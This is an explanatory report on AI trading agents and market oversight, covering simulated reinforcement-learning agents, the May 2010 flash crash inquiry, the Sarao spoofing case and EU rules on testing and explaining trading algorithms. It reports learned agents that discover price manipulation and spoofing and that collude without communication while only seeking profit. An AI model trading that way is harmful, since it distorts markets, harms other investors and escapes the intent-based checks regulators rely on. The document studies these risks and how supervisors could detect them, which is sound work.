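In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied manipulation through completed trades. In their simulated market, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. Ten small purchases therefore push the price up much more than one sale of the same total size pushes it down. If trading costs are low enough, a trader can profit by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones.

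The learning agent had 21 steps to trade and did not know how orders affected prices. At moderate volatility, it found profitable manipulative strategies even with little training data. It also outperformed a conventional method that knew the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters. At low volatility the conventional method did better, and at high volatility neither worked.

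Manipulation was the obvious strategy for the agent to find in this experiment. The agent had to begin and end with no shares, and prices had no trend, so it could profit dependably only by moving the price. The ABIDES trader is better evidence that an agent can discover manipulation while pursuing an ordinary goal. Tsaknaki and colleagues add that an agent can discover manipulation with little data and without a correct model of the market.

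### How far the results apply to real markets

The amount of training is an obvious reason to doubt that agents would learn to collude in live markets. The collusion experiments took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during US stock-market hours, that would be more than three years at the low end and about 8,500 at the high end. Markets change much faster than that, so agents learning live might never settle into a stable pattern.

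Dou and colleagues reply that firms train agents in simulators before using them, which makes billions of periods practical. This answers the objection about time but creates another problem, because the two agents in their study learned together and each adapted to the other's reactions. Two firms that train separately might produce agents with incompatible triggers, so that one mistakes the other's normal trading for cheating. Over-pruning seems more likely to survive separate training, because an agent can become too cautious through its own bad luck.

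Another objection is that firms would not use a lookup table with three inputs, and a more capable agent might recover from over-pruning by recognising that its losses came from noise. But Dou and colleagues found that giving agents more information about past trading strengthened price-trigger collusion, and their results also held when the market maker used Q-learning. The planning agents also suggest that greater sophistication need not restore competition. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) extends the forced-deviation approach to agents that use neural networks to split up large orders. Such tests matter because high profits alone don't show that the agents are responding to one another.

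The agents' similarity is perhaps a more serious limitation. Both used the same learning method and knew *v* exactly, while real firms disagree about what an asset is worth and trade over different horizons. A firm with a different method might profit by trading aggressively against a group of cautious agents. Dou and colleagues also gave the agents different values of α in some versions, but real firms differ much more than this.

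However, firms may be more alike than they appear. *Evolution of Market Microstructure* points out that agents trained on similar data, or built on the same underlying model, may share errors. If several firms bought the same trading agent, the assumption that agents are similar would become quite realistic.

Finally, none of these studies documents learned collusion in a live market, and the Dutch regulator found no agents of this type at the four firms it examined in 2022. Goldstein replies that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they would struggle to find a case even if one existed. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the frequency of collusion remains unknown. He also argues that the simulations are credible because AI agents, unlike human subjects, don't know whether they are in an experiment. This argument is less persuasive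 because it doesn't address the main doubt, which is whether the simulated market resembles a real one.

There is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce collusion without communication, but much weaker evidence that it does so in practice. Officials already take the possibility seriously. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of collusive trading agents in November 2026 (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

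### Conduct without agreement or intent

Some critics reject the word "collusion" altogether. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest against over-pruning. Two human traders who trade less after painful losses are cautious, and nobody would accuse them of forming a cartel. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, but they include it because its effects on profits and prices are largely the same.

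The dispute matters because competition law depends on similar distinctions. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to collusion in financial markets, and enforcement focuses on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. This is sensible for human traders, because they usually find it hard to sustain collusion without talking to each other, and investigators can look for their emails and phone calls.

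The simulated agents would leave no such messages, and their owners could truthfully say that they had told each agent only to maximise its own profit. An investigator could at least show that each agent's conduct depended on the other's under price-trigger collusion, but over-pruning involves no such dependence.

Spoofing law has a similar difficulty, since it also depends on the trader's intent. An investigator could show that a learned agent cancelled nearly all its large orders and profited from the resulting price moves. It is much less clear whether this amounts to intent, and whose intent it would be.

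A law that prohibited high profits would be worse, because it would also punish firms with better forecasts. Dou and colleagues could calculate the competitive profit only because they had built the market and knew every asset's value. Regulators of a real market have no such benchmark.

A rule could instead address how agents respond to one another. Before approving a trading agent, a regulator might put it in a simulator with other firms' agents, force one to deviate and see whether the others retaliate. No single firm could run this test properly, because it would need its competitors' agents. The test would also miss over-pruning, which produces no retaliation. To detect that, the regulator would have to check whether an agent keeps rejecting aggressive trades that would have increased its own profits.

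## The flash crash of May 2010 and its investigators

An overseer could not have judged the colluding agents one at a time, because their collusion depended on how each reacted to the other. The same difficulty arose in a real market on 6 May 2010, with much simpler programs. US share prices fell about 5% in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss within half an hour, with no news to explain either move. Investigators argued for years about the cause, even though they knew the selling rule at the centre of the event and had detailed trading records.

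### From 2:32 to 3:08

Much of the standard timeline comes from a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length.

Two securities, the E-mini and SPY, were central. The E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SPY is a fund that tracks the same index and trades on the stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

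Share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The regulators did not name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The order was deliberate, unlike the mistaken one behind the Nordic crash of 2022. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

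For about nine minutes, buyers including high-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs absorbed the sales. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling SPY or individual shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

From 2:41 p.m., the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes, and SPY fell with it. High-frequency traders had started to sell what they had bought, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

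By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the pause, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then set a new price by auction. The E-mini soon began to recover, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level.

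Many individual shares were still falling when the E-mini began to recover. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) give the example of Accenture, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Some market makers had withdrawn their real quotes and left only placeholders at prices they never expected anyone to accept. Orders to trade at any price then executed against these placeholders.

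Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a sale at half the 2:40 price stood.

### How the selling rule sped up

Selling a fixed share of volume is normally cautious. High volume often means many buyers, so the algorithm sells more when selling is easy. The rule works badly when intermediaries pass the same contracts back and forth, because volume then rises without new buyers.

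Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, including the first sale. If *S*ₜ is what the algorithm sells in minute *t* and *V*ₜ is total volume, then

*S*ₜ = 0.09 × *V*ₜ₋₁

*V*ₜ = 20,000 + *m* × *S*ₜ.

| Minute | Algorithm sells (*m* = 6) | Total volume (*m* = 6) | Algorithm sells (*m* = 12) | Total volume (*m* = 12) |
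|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 30,800 | 1,800 | 41,600 |
| 2 | 2,772 | 36,632 | 3,744 | 64,928 |
| 3 | 3,297 | 39,781 | 5,844 | 90,122 |
| 4 | 3,580 | 41,482 | 8,111 | 117,332 |

With six trades per contract, every extra 100 contracts of volume produce 0.09 × 6 × 100 = 54 more in the next minute, and the algorithm's sales level off at about 3,900 a minute, more than double their starting rate. With 12 trades per contract, every extra 100 produce 108 more, and sales keep growing until something else stops them. Sales level off on their own only below 1/0.09, or about 11, trades per contract. In both cases, the other investors trade as much as before.

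The algorithm's sales did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 by about 2:51, or more than 6,000 a minute. These figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from the loop, since volume also rose for other reasons.

An engineer reviewing the algorithm might well have objected that it had no price limit. The loop would have been harder to spot, because it depended on what the intermediaries did with the contracts after buying them.

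### Whether the sale was large enough

The CFTC already received daily trade and position data from the exchanges. It said that month that, shortly after markets closed on 6 May, it had sent "special call" letters to the ten traders with the largest positions in the June E-mini, asking for their positions and all communications about trading on that day and the day before. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the regulators' preliminary report on 18 May drew attention to one firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51.

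The final report, published in September, described two shortages of buyers, first in the E-mini and then in individual shares. It attributed the crash to the large sale in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers.

Waddell & Reed had pointed out in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading E-minis at the time. Its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, so it is reasonable to doubt that such a small share could move the whole market by 5%.

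In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimate how far the sale should have moved prices. They argue for measuring time in each market by counting trading events rather than hours. By this measure, a day in stock-index futures equals about 225 days in a typical share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in the futures is then like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days, which would clearly move its price.

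Kyle and Obizhaeva calibrated their formula on about 400,000 orders in US shares. For the 2010 sale, it predicts a fall of 0.61%, about 20 times the 0.03% that a conventional estimate gives. The actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling, which the formula does not account for, may explain some of the difference.

The speed of the algorithm's selling can't fully explain the crash either. The algorithm sold more than half of its contracts after the E-mini had reached its low, and it sold them faster than before, yet the price rose. The effect of its selling must have depended heavily on how many buyers were available at the time.

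### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had access to every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the buyer's and seller's accounts. More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days. Nobody had labelled these accounts as high-frequency traders or market makers, so the researchers classified them from their behaviour on the three days before the crash. To count as an intermediary, an account had to meet three conditions:

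- It traded at least ten contracts on one or more of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of daily volume of where it ended.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day counted as an intermediary if it finished the day within 500 contracts of its starting position and stayed within about 50 contracts of its final position for most of the day. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

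The high-frequency traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. These intermediaries could hold only a fraction of that, and most of it went to less regular traders, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

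To find out whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour, the researchers fitted the regression

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ,

where *y*ₜ is a group's position in second *t*, *p* is the price, Δ means the change over one second, and the sum covers the current second and the previous 20. The β's describe how the group's buying and selling moved with prices. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell when they fell, while market makers did the opposite. When prices fell during the crash, this relationship changed for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

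An overseer could therefore have had an account of the high-frequency traders' normal behavior that stayed accurate during the crash. It would not have predicted the crash, because the traders were behaving normally in an unusual market.

In an earlier version of the study, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The 2017 abstract reports only that their trading pattern did not change, which does not rule out that they worsened the crash. Traders who always sell into falling prices will make a large fall worse without doing anything new. The later version also notes that they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices fell further.

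The study's data included only orders that led to trades, so the researchers could not see orders that traders placed and then cancelled. To protect confidentiality, the study reported results for groups of accounts, which could hide one firm that behaved very differently from the other 15.

### When the markets came apart

Menkveld and Yueshen studied the links between markets. When arbitrage works, someone selling futures heavily in Chicago also reaches buyers in New York, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and resell the exposure there. If arbitrageurs stop, the seller reaches only the buyers in Chicago.

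Nobody can observe the strength of arbitrage directly, so the researchers measured how far prices for the same security differed between exchanges. They then used a method from factory quality control that sets a normal range for a measurement and raises an alert when the measurement leaves it. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) illustrates this with shares in 3M, whose price on the BATS exchange drifted away from its price elsewhere just before the steepest part of its fall. The 31 S&P 500 shares that crashed most heavily showed the same kind of warning. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that the shares whose links between exchanges broke first were also the first to crash.

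Menkveld and Yueshen also had the large seller's own trading records. When the price gap was widest, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than the price at which they could have sold SPY. The researchers estimate that trading under these conditions lost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of the value of the sale, which made it one of the main victims of a crash it may have helped cause.

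The timing suggests that the broken links deepened the crash but didn't start it. Menkveld and Yueshen date the break between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. By then, the E-mini had been falling quickly for at least two minutes. They call the evidence "suggestive" in their published paper, *The Flash Crash* (2019). To use price gaps as an alarm, an overseer would also need to know how often the gaps widen on days without a crash.

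Aldrich and colleagues measured how orders for SPY on Nasdaq, whose computers were in New Jersey, changed in the milliseconds after the E-mini's price moved in Chicago. Nasdaq traders normally reacted about seven or eight milliseconds later, and they kept reacting until the pause, even after the two prices had diverged. For the next eight minutes, while prices were recovering, no reaction was visible.

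Traders evidently still knew what was happening in the other market but weren't closing the price gap. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that many arbitrageurs had reached their position limits by the time of the recovery. They would have bought E-minis and sold SPY as prices fell, and their clearing firms would not have let them add to such large positions, however profitable the next trade looked. If so, limits that protected each firm also left the market more vulnerable. This is a conjecture, because confirming it would require the firms' internal records.

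### The case against Navinder Sarao

The 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged him with fraud and manipulation, and the CFTC brought a civil case. *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (Peterson, 2015) puts Sarao's alleged profits from spoofing the E-mini at $40 million.

The best price in an order book is level 1, the next best is level 2, and so on. The authorities alleged that Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 contracts at each of levels 4 to 7, or 2,400 contracts in total, and moved the orders as the price changed so that nobody could trade with them. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell. Terrence Hendershott, an economist working for the CFTC, found that such imbalances between buy and sell orders tended to come before price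 falls. The authorities also alleged that Sarao had contributed to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this allegation using every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini's order book. On 6 May, the first four price levels looked fairly balanced, but from the fifth onward there were far more sell orders than buy orders. That fits the allegation, but several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash.

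They then used 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011 to estimate how sell orders at each level affected the price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at levels 4 to 7 lowered the price by an estimated 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is 0.01%. The E-mini had fallen by about 500 basis points during the crash. Leaving out 6 May reduced the estimate to 0.0084, which was no longer statistically significant.

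Sarao's orders could have had this effect repeatedly while they stayed in the order book. But even if it recurred every five seconds for an hour, the total would be 720 × 0.0135, or about 10 basis points, which is 2% of the fall. Hendershott's estimate was similar in size, so the two sides disagreed more about what the average effect implied for 6 May than about the effect itself.

An average over 34 mostly ordinary days may also be a poor guide to a market that had almost run out of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some algorithms might have read the deeper levels of the order book and left the market because of what they found there. Nobody can rule this out without knowing how those algorithms worked. Their study, whose researchers included former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, still concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016).

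Whether Sarao caused the crash mattered in court because US sentencing guidelines take account of "reasonably foreseeable" financial harm, as World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* explains. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but the plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

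### Which facts remained in dispute

The main accounts agree that a very large seller met a market with few buyers, that intermediaries could hold only a small part of what it sold, and that arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure to shares. Aldrich and colleagues, who had finer data than the regulators published, concluded that the official explanation was consistent with the evidence.

Investigators agreed less about what the seller had done. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would trade immediately, and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Their evidence is more direct and supports the view that the algorithm was actively using up buy orders.

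The reason for the recovery is less certain. The usual explanation is that the five-second pause gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the recovery also started immediately after a change in the public reports of SPY trades. These reports had been arriving later and later since the crash began, so anyone relying on them saw old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the trades as late. Traders may have left because they distrusted the data and returned once the labels showed why it looked wrong, or the delays may have been a harmless result of heavy trading. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know which algorithms used the reports and what made them stop trading.

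Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a cause, not about the data. If the crash required both the large sale and a shortage of buyers, removing either one would have prevented it. Each therefore passes the usual test of a cause, and no evidence could show that the sale was 60% responsible. A prosecutor wants to know what one person's orders changed, while an exchange mostly wants to know where to intervene and can pause trading without settling who was to blame.

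### Whether the investigators succeeded

The investigation was arguably a success. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September. The main mechanism in those findings has held up well. Regulators began acting before the final report. Two days after the preliminary report, the chair of the SEC testified that the agency was already working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

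This is good evidence that the crash was not a complete mystery. Yueshen's remark that "we still don't understand the true cause" seems too pessimistic about the mechanism, but fair about what set off the crash and how much each factor contributed. Those questions were hard even though the investigators had several advantages. The seller could state its rule in one sentence, a single exchange held all the E-mini trades, and the sale was large enough to stand out.

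The US Treasury market's swing on 15 October 2014 was harder to explain. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, with no clear trigger. Five official bodies examined the trading records and reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. They grouped accounts by type of firm, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues had grouped them by trading pattern. Detailed records were much less helpful without an obvious large order to start from. Kyle and Obizhaeva, who apparently misdate the event to 2016, left it out of their study of crashes because there were no data on the size of the trades that set it off.

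### Investigating learned models

Later rules filled some of the gaps in the records. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order in US shares and options from arrival to execution or cancellation. This would help reveal spoofing, which Kirilenko and colleagues could not see in records of completed trades. The database doesn't cover futures, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to match records from two systems to within a few milliseconds. Regulators have also required firms to keep more records about their algorithms. In the EU, these records include which algorithm was responsible for a trade.

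These records show what an algorithm did, but not what it would have done in other circumstances. For the 2010 seller, investigators could work that out from the 9% rule. If a learned model had placed the orders, they would need to run it again. That would require the exact weights in use at 2:32, since the firm might have retrained the model that night. It would also require the data the model received, with arrival times, because a delayed price feed could change its decisions. Investigators would also need any memory the model carried over from earlier messages, such as the order-book model's fading tally, and any random numbers it used.

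With a saved copy of a learned trading model and its input data, investigators could run a test that they could not run on the human traders of 2010. They could delete Sarao's orders from the data, rerun the model, and see whether it still withdrew from the market. A firm could similarly rerun a language-model trader without the insider tip.

The answer would be reliable only up to the first order that changed. After that, other traders would have seen a different market and reacted to it, so the recorded prices would no longer apply. To follow the effects further, investigators would have to run the main firms' models together in a simulated exchange and make some assumption about how human traders would behave. They could then simulate the afternoon a thousand times with Sarao's orders and a thousand times without, and compare how often the market crashed.

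## What regulators require trading firms to explain

Whether investigators can rerun a learned model after a crash depends partly on what regulators required the firm to keep and understand beforehand. In the EU, *Article 17 Algorithmic trading* of MiFID II, the main law on securities markets, sets out the general duties of firms that trade by computer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, gives the details.

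Neither law specifically addresses AI. On 26 February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained how it thinks the two laws apply to learned models in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why. But ESMA wrote it for the national regulators who inspect trading firms, so those regulators may question a firm that ignores it.

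### Which models the rules cover

MiFID II treats trading as algorithmic if a computer automatically determines any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. ESMA interprets this broadly. Trading is still algorithmic if a trader approves every order before it goes out, because the computer chose the price or size. A learned model that never sends orders can also bring a firm under the rules if its output influences an algorithm that does. The rules therefore still apply when machine learning only supplies a price or volatility figure to the trading algorithm, a distinction that firms made to the Dutch regulator.

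The rules on algorithmic trading do not cover a model that only informs a person. If a model predicts that the euro will fall, and a trader reads the forecast, decides to sell €15 million and enters the order by hand, this is not algorithmic trading. It becomes algorithmic trading if the trader instead gives the sale to a program that splits it into small orders, even though the forecast may be equally opaque in both cases.

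### Testing a model that nobody specified

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, RTS 6 requires it to have methods for testing that the algorithm does not "behave in an unintended manner". The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets and must not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm runs these tests in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management authorises the release. The firm must decide in advance how many securities the algorithm may trade, how large its positions may be and how many exchanges it may use.

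A tester can check a conventional program against its designers' specification, but a learned agent has no such specification. The simulated trader that discovered spoofing was trying to make a profit, as its designers had asked. To apply the rule to such an agent, a firm would first have to write down how the agent should behave, including which profitable actions it must not take, and then look for breaches in a simulator where prices respond to the agent's orders. RTS 6 requires firms to adapt their tests to the markets where the algorithm will run, but it doesn't specify how realistically the test market must respond.

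The annual stress tests are more precise but reveal less about the model. A firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests whether the computers can handle the load, but not whether the model's decisions are sensible. The 2010 selling algorithm, which sold faster as volume rose, might well have passed.

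### What a firm must record

A firm must record when each material change to its trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. Under Article 17, firms that use high-frequency techniques must also store time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations. After a crash, an investigator could use these records to see what the algorithm did and who had last changed it.

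The list does not include a copy of the old weights, though a regulator might argue that Article 17 covers them because it requires records sufficient to monitor compliance. A firm that retrained its model every night and overwrote the old version could produce all four facts about the version that caused the trouble without being able to run it. Copies of a small model would take little storage. The order-book model discussed earlier has 8.2 million weights, or about 33 megabytes at four bytes each, so nightly copies for a year of 250 trading days would need about 8 gigabytes. The market data that the model received would take much more.

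A regulator can also demand a description of the nature of a firm's strategies, along with their limits, risk controls and test results. A firm could honestly give a wrong description, as Kelly and colleagues seem to have done for their market-timing model, at least for the version that Nagel analysed. A regulator who relied on that description would have expected the wrong behaviour in a market where returns tend to reverse.

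The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. The *Algorithmic Trading* part of the PRA Rulebook requires firms supervised by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority to write and keep a description of each strategy and its limits. The FCA Handbook contains the UK's version of RTS 6, with the same articles on test environments and controlled deployment.

### Where one strategy ends

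MiFID II and RTS 6 require firms to describe and test each algorithmic trading strategy, but they don't define what a strategy is. ESMA worries that some firms may treat many different activities as one strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. Either practice makes it harder for a supervisor to identify which strategy caused disorderly trading.

ESMA defines a trading strategy as a set of decision logic that autonomously pursues "a defined trading objective", such as market making, arbitrage or cheap execution, using one or more algorithms. The strategy must also produce observable trading behaviour, and the firm must be able to test the strategy and distinguish it from its others.

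This works fairly well for learned models because it doesn't require anyone to have written the logic. It also encourages firms to test whole strategies. If the models used by the currency dealer described at the start all serve the single objective of managing its holdings, they form one strategy, and testing only the forecaster would not be enough.

The definition is harder to apply to an agent whose only instruction is to make money. Such an agent might quote prices like a market maker in the morning and chase a trend in the afternoon. A supervisor could trace a burst of bad orders to the agent, but describing its activity as "making a profit" would not distinguish it from the rest of the firm's trading. The firm could partly solve this by restricting the agent's actions, for example by letting it choose only how to split up client orders.

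Testing one strategy at a time would also miss conduct that arises between firms. In the collusion experiments, holding back was profitable for an agent only because the other agent did the same.

### How small updates add up

A firm must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing a data feed. But firms retrain their models often, and a full test each time would be expensive, so they have good reason to treat most retraining as routine. ESMA warns that small recalibrations could add up to an untested material change in the model's output.

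Here is how this might happen. A model sells 50 futures contracts for every cent that the price falls, and selling 100 contracts pushes the price down by another cent. After a one-cent fall, the model sells 50 contracts. This lowers the price by half a cent, so the model sells 25 more, and so on. The total approaches 100 contracts. More generally, if the model sells *k* contracts per cent, with *k* below 100, the total is

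*k* + *k*(*k*/100) + *k*(*k*/100)² + … = *k*/(1 − *k*/100).

The firm retrains the model every weekend, and each new version happens to react 2% more strongly than the last. The firm's policy requires a full test only if a new version's reaction differs from the previous version's by more than 5%.

| Weekly updates | Contracts sold per cent of fall | Change from previous version | Total sold after a one-cent fall |
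|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | 100 |
| 13 | 65 | 2% | 183 |
| 26 | 84 | 2% | 512 |
| 34 | 98 | 2% | about 5,000 |
| 36 | 102 | 2% | grows until something stops it |

No update triggers a test. After 26 weeks, the model's first reaction has grown by two-thirds, but its total selling has grown fivefold. After 36 weeks, each round of selling lowers the price enough to cause a larger round. The 2010 selling algorithm could have entered a similar loop if the contracts it sold had been resold often enough.

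An attribution chart might look the same every week, because the recent price change keeps the same share of the total importance if all the model's reactions grow in proportion. Replaying recorded prices would show the stronger first reaction but not the loop, because recorded prices don't respond to the model's sales.

Under a better policy, the firm would compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test. With a limit of 10%, it would test again after five updates, when the total had risen only from 100 contracts to 123. It would run about ten full tests a year instead of 52.

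The same fault can appear without retraining. If other traders withdrew until 50 contracts could move the price by a cent, the original model would also keep selling without end. ESMA's definition of a material change covers modifications to the firm's own systems, so the traders' withdrawal would not count as one. The firm would have to notice the fault through monitoring or the annual validation.

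### Who has to understand the model

RTS 6 divides responsibility for understanding a firm's trading algorithms among its staff. Compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. The firm must employ enough people with technical knowledge of the algorithms, strategies and tests. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough knowledge and authority to challenge the people running an algorithm when its trading looks disorderly or abusive.

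Once a year, the risk management department writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, strategies and controls. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. ESMA expects firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6 and give reasons. It also wants national regulators to assess how firms take account of AI in this process.

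These duties still apply when a firm buys its model from a supplier. The firm needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet them, and ESMA expects the firm's contracts to give it sufficient access to information. That access could be difficult to get for a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The firm could test the model's answers, but it couldn't use probes or steering as researchers did with Gemma, whose weights are public. It might not know when the supplier had updated the model unless the contract required notice.

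Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how their firm's trading algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this rule that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

A firm could object that this turns a requirement for staff knowledge into a requirement for the models themselves. A compliance officer might understand in general what data a network receives, what it is allowed to do and how often its forecasts are wrong, without being able to explain any particular forecast. A non-binding briefing can't create a new duty, and ESMA doesn't define an adequate explanation. However, the introduction to RTS 6 states that the regular self-assessment should give a firm "a full understanding" of its algorithms and the risks of algorithmic trading. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so a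 strict reading would rule out many models already in use. The introduction to an EU law explains its purpose and doesn't impose duties, but this one suggests that the Commission wanted firms to have more than a vague idea of how an algorithm works.

Explaining how AI affects an algorithm is often easier than explaining the AI itself. For example, suppose an algorithm must sell 100,000 shares over a day in line with trading volume. A learned model predicts that 30% of the volume will come in the last hour, while the average over the past month is 20%. If the firm replaces the model's forecast with the average, the algorithm leaves 20,000 shares for the last hour instead of 30,000. The AI therefore delays the sale of 10,000 shares. A compliance officer can understand and check this effect without knowing why the model predicted higher volume in the last hour.

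This approach works less well when AI controls more of the process. If a single agent decides whether, when and how to trade, the firm can only replace it with a completely different trader. Comparing the two would show that they behave differently, but not why.

### Whether an attribution chart would be enough

RTS 6 doesn't name any method for explaining a model. The table below gives a judgement of how much a chart of attribution scores would help a firm meet each duty, given the weaknesses of such scores.

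| Duty | Who must understand what | Would a chart be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding (RTS 6) | Compliance staff: how the algorithms operate | Helpful, but they also need to know what the system does with the model's output |
| Technical knowledge (RTS 6) | Staff who manage the algorithms: the systems, strategies and tests | No |
| No unintended behaviour (RTS 6) | Testers and the person who authorises release: how the algorithm acts, including under stress | No; this requires tests of behaviour |
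| Annual validation (RTS 6) | Risk staff, auditors and senior managers: whether algorithms and controls meet the rules | Only as supporting evidence |
| Description of strategies (MiFID II) | The regulator: what the firm's strategies are | No; a list of inputs doesn't describe a strategy |
| Effect of AI on decisions (ESMA briefing) | The firm: how AI changes what its algorithms do | Possibly for a simple forecaster, but not for an agent |

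*The AI Act is coming for your trading system* (Glah, 2026) gives an example of what a compliance officer might need. Glah, who founded a company that sells software in this area, imagines an execution system that suddenly trades EUR/USD much more aggressively at 10:17 on a volatile morning. The cause might be an order book imbalance, a recent recalibration, bad data or an unexpected interaction.

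Suppose an attribution chart gives order book imbalance the highest score. The score could reflect a real imbalance, a false one reported by a faulty data feed, or a newly retrained model that overreacts to ordinary imbalances. The officer could test these explanations by running last week's version of the model on the same data. If that version doesn't trade aggressively, the retraining probably changed the response. If it does, the officer can replace the suspect feed with data from another supplier and run the model again. These tests are simple, but they only work if the firm has kept the old version and the data.

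### The AI Act leaves trading alone

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest requirements short of a ban on systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including two from finance: judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. ESMA confirms that the high-risk category currently excludes AI-based algorithmic trading, though the list is reviewed annually.

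Even some AI closely connected with trading is not classed as high-risk. On its *Essential Services* page, the European Commission gives the example of a system used only to decide whether to lend clients money against their existing securities. The system is excluded because the Commission doesn't regard this credit as an essential service.

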